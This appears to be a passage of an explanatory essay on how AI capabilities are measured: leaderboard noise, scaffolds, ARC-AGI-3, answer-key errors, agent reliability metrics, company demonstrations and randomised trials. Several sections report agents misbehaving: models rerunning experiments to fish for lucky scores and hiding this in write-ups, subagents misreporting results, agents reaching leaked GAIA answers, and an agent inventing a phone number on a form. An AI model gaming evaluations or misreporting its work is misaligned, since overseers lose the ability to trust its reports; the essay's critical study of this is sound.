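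LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that both ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit such noise by testing many versions. If those margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating.

LMArena's better argument is that new votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck. It estimates that scores are inflated by about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

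The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but described the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, points out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the versions' ratings are assumed to vary, which is a good reason to ignore both figures. However, the rebuttal's own simulation measured only luck, because it used identical submissions, and real versions differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may be luck, but a company that finds the version voters actually prefer keeps that advantage no matter how many votes are cast.

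LMArena sees this as a service that helps companies identify their best model. It does so only to the extent that Arena votes reflect quality elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test made to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not show that human voters would respond the same way. It is still reasonable to worry that access to Arena data gives some companies an advantage, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

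LMArena denies favouring large companies and says any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. Several of the critics disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this reply and thought it missed the point, because hiding the other scores lets a company cherry-pick. A reader who sees one model leading another by 10 points cannot tell how many versions the developer tested to get that lead.

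### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues used two scaffolds to test agents on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Anthropic's Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Testing with only one scaffold would therefore have favoured one company's models.

Scaffolds built for a specific benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. Costs varied more than scores. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by two percentage points.

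Kapoor and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In their abstract, they write that longer reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date. Results from newer models show that the choice of software can still change a score greatly.

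*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. The games use no language and need no specialist knowledge. Human testers could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent at launch in March 2026. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

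Part of the difficulty came from how the test handled memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress a long history to fit the context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of turning on these features for GPT-5.6 Sol.

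In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out software custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports scores for both the standard setup and one that uses the developer's own memory features.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory features. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the memory features, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning level. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November, but does not distinguish between the two setups.

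OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the use of that figure. The headline overstates the role of the harness, the software surrounding the model. The memory features contain no information about the games, and human players also remember their recent thoughts. Even without these features, Astra scored more than 60 points higher than GPT-5.5 had four months earlier. But comparing the 99.9% with another company's score on the standard setup would be misleading.

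A low score can therefore become outdated within months. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. With the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize declined to call the model human-level in general, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Published scores can also change without a new test. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that five figures had changed. The model's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back.

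### Errors in the answer key

When a system disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team converted the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, so that a program could grade them.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without human hints, at an average cost of under $3. Graders had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. The team also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so it widened the grading key.

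People tend to recheck an answer key where a strong system disagrees with it, which can raise that system's score. An expert who has seen the system's answer is also not a fully independent judge. The bias is probably small in this case, because two wrong calculations are unlikely to produce the same obscure number.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If the key is wrong on 5 per cent of tasks, a perfect system scores only 95 per cent, and all its apparent failures are errors in the key. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, and agents score much higher on the remaining 26.

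TheoPhysEval is weaker evidence about which agent is best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and Astra solved the same 46 plus three more. If the two agents were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the same agent solved all three problems on which their results differed. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per setup, so another run might give a different gap.

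Chandra and colleagues also repeated the test without web access, and both agents solved 46 problems. Many problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, so the researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. This knowledge is useful in a research assistant, and using it is not cheating because the final answers were unpublished. A few answers may still have leaked, since some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

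TheoPhysEval is a good measure of the ability to carry out a well-defined research calculation. Its problems mostly extend a known result with known techniques. Physicists also have to build theories and decide which questions are worth asking, and when a problem proves too hard, they look for an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are not good at changing direction in this way, but they base this on their own experience, not on the test.

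### Four parts of reliability

Even a perfect benchmark can hide how a system fails. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent scores zero on web benchmarks whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to measure what an average score leaves out. It divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics.

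| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence is informative | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
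| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how much harm results | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks where it states 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the AUROC of the agent's confidence, with successes and failures in place of patients with and without sepsis. The Brier score combines the two by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

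The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked its actions for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

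### Measuring consistency

The metric for success or failure is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. The sum runs over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest. For each task, *p* is either 1 or 0, so (2*p* − 1)² is 1 and the agent scores 1. Another agent has even odds on every task, so *p* is always ½ and it scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent, but an employer could learn which jobs to give the consistent agent and would have to check everything the other one did.

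With only five runs, the measured score is a little too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success cannot succeed exactly two and a half times, so it scores at least 0.04 on each task, and sometimes it succeeds or fails all five times by luck. Its average score would be 0.2 when it should be 0.

An agent that fails every task every time scores 1 for consistency, so a high score does not mean that an agent is good. On the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solved 16.7 per cent of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. Consistent failure may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They attribute this finding to larger models having more ways to attempt a task, which makes their runs vary more.

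Consistency across repeated runs matters a great deal for unsupervised work such as automated refunds, where a company needs every attempt to succeed. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of solving a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent attempts, but it has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The team calculates overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. It reports safety separately because an average could obscure rare but severe failures.

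The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and agents on the tracker kept between 76 and 96 per cent of their usual accuracy. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not consistently improve. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80 per cent of tasks but had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help to users in finding the tasks it had failed. Newer models broke fewer rules, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

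The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. On the tracker, the least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7 per cent and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80 per cent and 0.85. Reliability has less room to improve because the least accurate agent is already much closer to the maximum of 1. The most accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score is about three quarters smaller in accuracy and about half smaller in reliability. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the contrast is milder than in the raw scores.

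The metrics are not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended them to be. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy cannot score below 0.64 for consistency of success, and one with 99 per cent accuracy cannot score below 0.96. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.91 at 90 per cent. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised reliability somewhat, which makes the weak results on GAIA more notable.

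### The authors' corrections

The consistency formula in the first version of the paper mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all succeed or all fail. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore looked as inconsistent as one with a 50% chance of success. The corrected formula gives the agent with four successes 0.36 for the task. Four readers reported the error independently and are thanked by name on Princeton University's tracker.

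The mistake exaggerated the unreliability the paper was meant to measure. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, announced the first results and gave a range of 30 to 75 per cent for this kind of consistency. The tracker now shows scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Some of the increase may come from newer models and other repairs to the test. The team says the overall trend remained after the correction.

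The team also closed three routes that could lead agents to the GAIA answers:

- The software stored the correct answer in a file that the agent could open.
- The names of folders revealed that the task came from GAIA, which told the agent what to search for.
- Copies of the answers were available online, and the team found many cases in which an agent went straight to one.

Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier catalogued this kind of leakage in hundreds of other researchers' papers, so expertise alone is not enough to prevent it. The audit also found faults that had made agents look worse than they were. For example, a missing piece of software had caused them to fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

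### How far the results apply

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, and another might produce a different pattern, as happened on Online Mind2Web. Neither benchmark resembles a project that lasts for days. Researchers can study such projects with open-world evaluations, which closely examine what a system did on one long, real task.

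The age of the models is an even larger limitation. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in May, four months before GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. Running Astra through the same reliability tests would help show whether it is much more reliable than its predecessors or only more accurate. Until then, the paper is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weak evidence about how reliable the best agents are now.

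Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. For an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day, 99 per cent accuracy means 100 mistakes daily, and 99.999 per cent means one every ten days. A coding assistant can be useful with much lower accuracy if a programmer checks its work.

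## Company demonstrations re-examined by outsiders

A project that takes days is hard to turn into a benchmark, because few testers can afford hundreds of runs and no program can easily grade the result. Companies therefore often advertise their agents with one large project and their own account of how it went. To judge such an account, outsiders need to know what the company gave the agents, how many attempts failed, how much people helped and how well the finished product works.

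### An operating system for $916.92

On 19 May 2026, Google (2026) announced in *Google Antigravity Built an OS* that a team of agents had built an operating system "from a single prompt". The system could run a version of the video game Doom. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model Google launched that week, and ran in Antigravity, Google's software for running agents. The job took 93 subagents (helpers that other agents start and direct) and 15,314 calls to the model, and would have cost a customer $916.92.

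Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim that same week in AI as Normal Technology. They call the "single prompt" misleading, because Google disclosed halfway through its post that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. This may be too harsh, because the thousands of lines may be standing instructions for Google's agents, with a separate short request for an operating system. Google made the remark while describing how it organised the agents into types, such as an Orchestrator that hands out work, a Worker that writes code and an Auditor that looks for cheating.

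The difference matters to customers because Google offers the same set-up to subscribers who pay $200 a month. If the instructions are general, a subscriber could ask for a different program in a few sentences, but if they are full of advice about operating systems, the subscriber would have to write equivalent advice for each new project. Google has not released the instructions, so outsiders can't tell which kind they are. Rabanser and colleagues also question whether Google tuned the whole scaffold to this one task.

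Google also wrote that the agents had no guidance or corrections from a human, but it did not define what would count as either. Rabanser and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had restarted, approved or fixed anything during the final run, or how many attempts came before it. There were certainly earlier attempts, since Google recounts that the first complete build finished suspiciously fast because the agents had found conversations from past runs that the staff had forgotten to delete. The $916.92 therefore seems to cover only the successful run, not the earlier attempts or the engineers' time.

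The agents could also have copied existing code. Small operating systems are a common undergraduate project, and many are online. Google itself asked whether the result was "real intelligence or just regurgitation", and responded by having the agents build a small version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. But AlphaZero is also a published method that many programmers have reimplemented, so this does little to rule out copying. Comparing the agents' code with public code would have been a more direct test, but Google reported no such comparison. Outsiders could not make one either, because Google released neither the code nor the logs (the record of everything the agents did).

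Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for giving the exact cost and the number of tokens (about 2.6 billion), details that many similar reports leave out. Google also volunteered the story about cheating and listed what the system lacked, including floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers handle fractions) and sandboxing, which isolates a faulty or malicious program from the rest of the machine.

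Rabanser and colleagues still think the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for a very long time without getting stuck or confused. A reader commented under their post that an account nobody can verify hardly supports that conclusion. The objection is reasonable, especially because Google describes a timer that shuts down and replaces agents that hang. Similar projects whose code outsiders can inspect provide better evidence.

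### Open-world evaluations

Rabanser and colleagues want independent groups to run such demonstrations properly, and they don't want researchers to dismiss them as advertising. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explains how to run them. An open-world evaluation gives an AI system one or a handful of tasks that would take a person days or weeks. The system works in a real setting as far as possible, people may help when it gets stuck, and the evaluators judge it mainly by reading its logs closely.

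The case for open-world evaluation is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. A benchmark task needs a precise goal and an automatic grader, and developers can use both to train a model on similar tasks. Scores may then rise faster than the ability to do messier work. An agent may also fail a benchmark task because a website asks it to prove it is human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can complete that step and let the agent continue. The aim is to find out what agents can do at their best, as an early warning of what may soon be cheap and common.

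People can easily judge the same demonstration by different standards, as they did with two projects from early 2026. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for a week to build a web browser of more than a million lines of code. Users then complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program, and that the browser froze on its welcome page. Kapoor and colleagues consider both projects very impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for long periods, but less impressive as software for people to use. Neither project had said clearly which of these it was testing.

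Their recommendations for anyone running such a test are:

- Say what the test measures and what success would imply.
- Decide what help people may give, and record when, why and how they gave it.
- Do trial runs first to find faults in the software around the model.
- Report the cost.
- Study the logs as well as the outcome, and consider having a second system monitor the agent as it works.
- Release the logs so that others can check the analysis.

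Even a well-run test of this kind has limits. A single run cannot show how often an agent would succeed, and it is a poor way to compare two models because the same model might do better or worse on another attempt. Logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for people to read in full. If the agent can use the internet, it may find a solution someone has already posted.

### An app in the App Store

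Kapoor and colleagues followed their own advice in the first experiment of CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry run open-world evaluations. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the coding easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle the rest of the job, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and its human reviewers.

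The researchers first spent about eight hours and $50 setting up the computer and accounts. The agent then took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app accounted for only about $25. Most of the money went on checking for a reply from Apple every five minutes. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

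People stepped in five times. Four were because of Apple's rules, such as a login that requires a human, or faults in the experiment. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent could not find login details that the researchers had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers noticed the false number only in a later check. The finished app works well except for a sound switch that does nothing.

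Kapoor and colleagues, who warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings, conclude that the agent came extremely close to doing the whole job alone. That conclusion is fair for a simple app, but Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how an agent would respond to a rejection. It also gives no success rate, although a spammer might not need a high one. If only one submission in five succeeded, each published app would still cost about $125, plus occasional checking.

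### Handing a research question to an agent

AI companies make some of their boldest claims about AI research. If AI systems could do that research without people, each generation could build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported in a headline that the model had done this "autonomously". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention this work.

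Kirgis and colleagues, working as part of CRUX, devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams with finished papers that were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. Each team wrote down its paper's main question without hinting at promising approaches, and the agent tried to answer it by writing its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

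One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that predicts from tables of data could detect that new data differ from its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing and full web access.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors also found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own early approaches.

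The agents failed at deciding what to do next. They tested a promising idea on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was poor and moved to something less ambitious. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of ways to detect changed data, failed, and argued that no method of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

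Both agents could have another copy of the model review their drafts. This reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. A researcher might have started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

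Kirgis and colleagues recorded the help they gave. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Most of the same failures appeared, but this agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

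The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could affect a close decision, but they don't explain the page limit or the tiny datasets. The small number of papers is a more serious weakness, because two questions cannot show how agents would do on AI research in general. Much of that research involves improving a number that a program can measure, which agents already do well.

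Submitting AI-written papers to ordinary peer review would avoid the graders' bias, but a developer could submit many papers and report only those that reviewers accepted. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, disclosed all four of their attempts to produce a paper automatically. Three failed, and a new venue for papers with AI systems as first authors accepted the fourth. Agents' best results were also better than their typical ones on *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks based on published papers. In one run an agent beat the published solution to a task from a leading conference, but agents could not do this reliably.

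### Agents that overstate their own results

An agent's report on its own work also has to be checked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a new method of post-training. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used to train AI models.

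On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain over a strong existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so its result may be weak evidence of what Anthropic's strongest models could do.

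Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. A company can similarly raise its Chatbot Arena score by testing many private versions of a model. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns could raise the score by luck, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as new while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of delegating it.

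Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this sort. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent had been instructed to check their work and caught every case. The difference between the studies can't simply be that one used a more honest model, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both and accurately reported its negative result in one of them. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch's was to beat an existing method's score, which rewards a lucky run, whereas a research paper can report that an idea failed. Both studies had so few runs that this is only a plausible guess.

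Knowing about the human technique did not fully solve Epoch's task either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, released while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor results. The models therefore also had difficulty carrying out an idea, which is slightly at odds with the strong engineering that Kirgis and colleagues saw.

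AI may still be speeding up AI research despite these findings, since an agent that cannot complete a project alone can save a researcher weeks of engineering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

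Results like these also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to get AI systems to do three of his own work tasks, and they failed all three. In October, Epoch tried Fable 5.1 and Astra on 11 tasks from its own work, and they met about 65 per cent of its standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks differed, so the two results don't show the rate of progress. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers.

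### A discovery in a DNA database

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported the dispute that followed in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

Biologists will have to judge whether the discovery is real. A computer search can find genes that appear to work together, but only laboratory experiments can show what they do. In early October, nobody yet knew the system's function.

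The finding may not be new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it, although Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If that is right, the two groups made the finding independently, which would make it more credible, but Anthropic could no longer claim to be the only one to have made it.

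Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A biologist who tells the agents which families of enzymes to examine has done an important part of the work. Even successful laboratory tests can't show how much guidance the agents received. Determining that would require the full instructions and logs, including those from any earlier searches that found nothing.

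### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, outsiders can check whether a result is correct without trusting the company that announces it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, and OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the ordinary proof.

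Anyone can download such a proof and check it on their own computer. The result does not depend on how much people helped or on whether the model that wrote the proof is trustworthy.

A person still has to read the statement Lean checked. If someone has defined a term wrongly, the proof may be valid but establish something easier than the famous problem. The reader should also have Lean list the proof's assumptions, in case the author added an extra axiom or left a gap. These checks take expertise, but a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

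Lean cannot show whether a proof is new or important, or who had the main idea. It also helps only where someone can write down exactly what counts as success. Programmers can use it to prove that software meets an exact specification, but Google's request for an operating system that could run Doom did not provide one.

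## Randomised trials of claimed benefits

An AI system can be good at a task and still not help its user much. The user has to describe the task, wait for an answer, decide whether to trust it and fix any mistakes. A patient who leaves out an important symptom will get worse advice than the system could have given. Someone who already works quickly has less to gain, and a student who lets a chatbot do an exercise may get a better mark but learn less.

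Testimonials and surveys are often misleading because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and they tend to use it where they expect it to help. Users also never see how the same task would have gone without it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use the tool, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be similar on average in everything else, including skill and enthusiasm, so the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool.

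### Developers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

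The measured effect was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

after an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19 per cent, so the developers were slower with AI. They had expected to take 24 per cent less time, and when the trial was over they still believed that they had taken 20 per cent less. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they were finishing in 80 minutes when they actually took 119. Experts in economics and machine learning did even worse, predicting savings of 39 and 38 per cent.

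The developers forecast reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and the trial relied on their reports of how long each task took. But they misjudged how much time the tasks they did with AI would have taken otherwise, having never done those same tasks without AI.

The results also depended on the outcome measured. Some earlier studies had found gains by counting lines of code or changes submitted. In METR's trial, developers produced 47 per cent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large benefit.

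Screen recordings showed that developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore say that AI might still have saved time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

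The plausible range was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent slower. AI coding tools have improved greatly since the trial, so its estimate is out of date, but it is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, because the plausible ranges run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits.

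METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty, and leaving out such tasks makes a trial underestimate the benefit of AI. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

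METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran.

The developers' reluctance shows how much they value AI, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saves. Participants in the first trial had also believed they were faster, and some found working with AI less effortful, which is reason enough to prefer it. METR's belief that developers had become faster by early 2026 is plausible given how much agents improved, but it rests mainly on conversations with participants. METR calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

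METR is considering several other designs. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also solve that problem, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might volunteer. Shorter trials with higher pay may be the simplest improvement.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

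In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. The options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider.

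The researchers gave these scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
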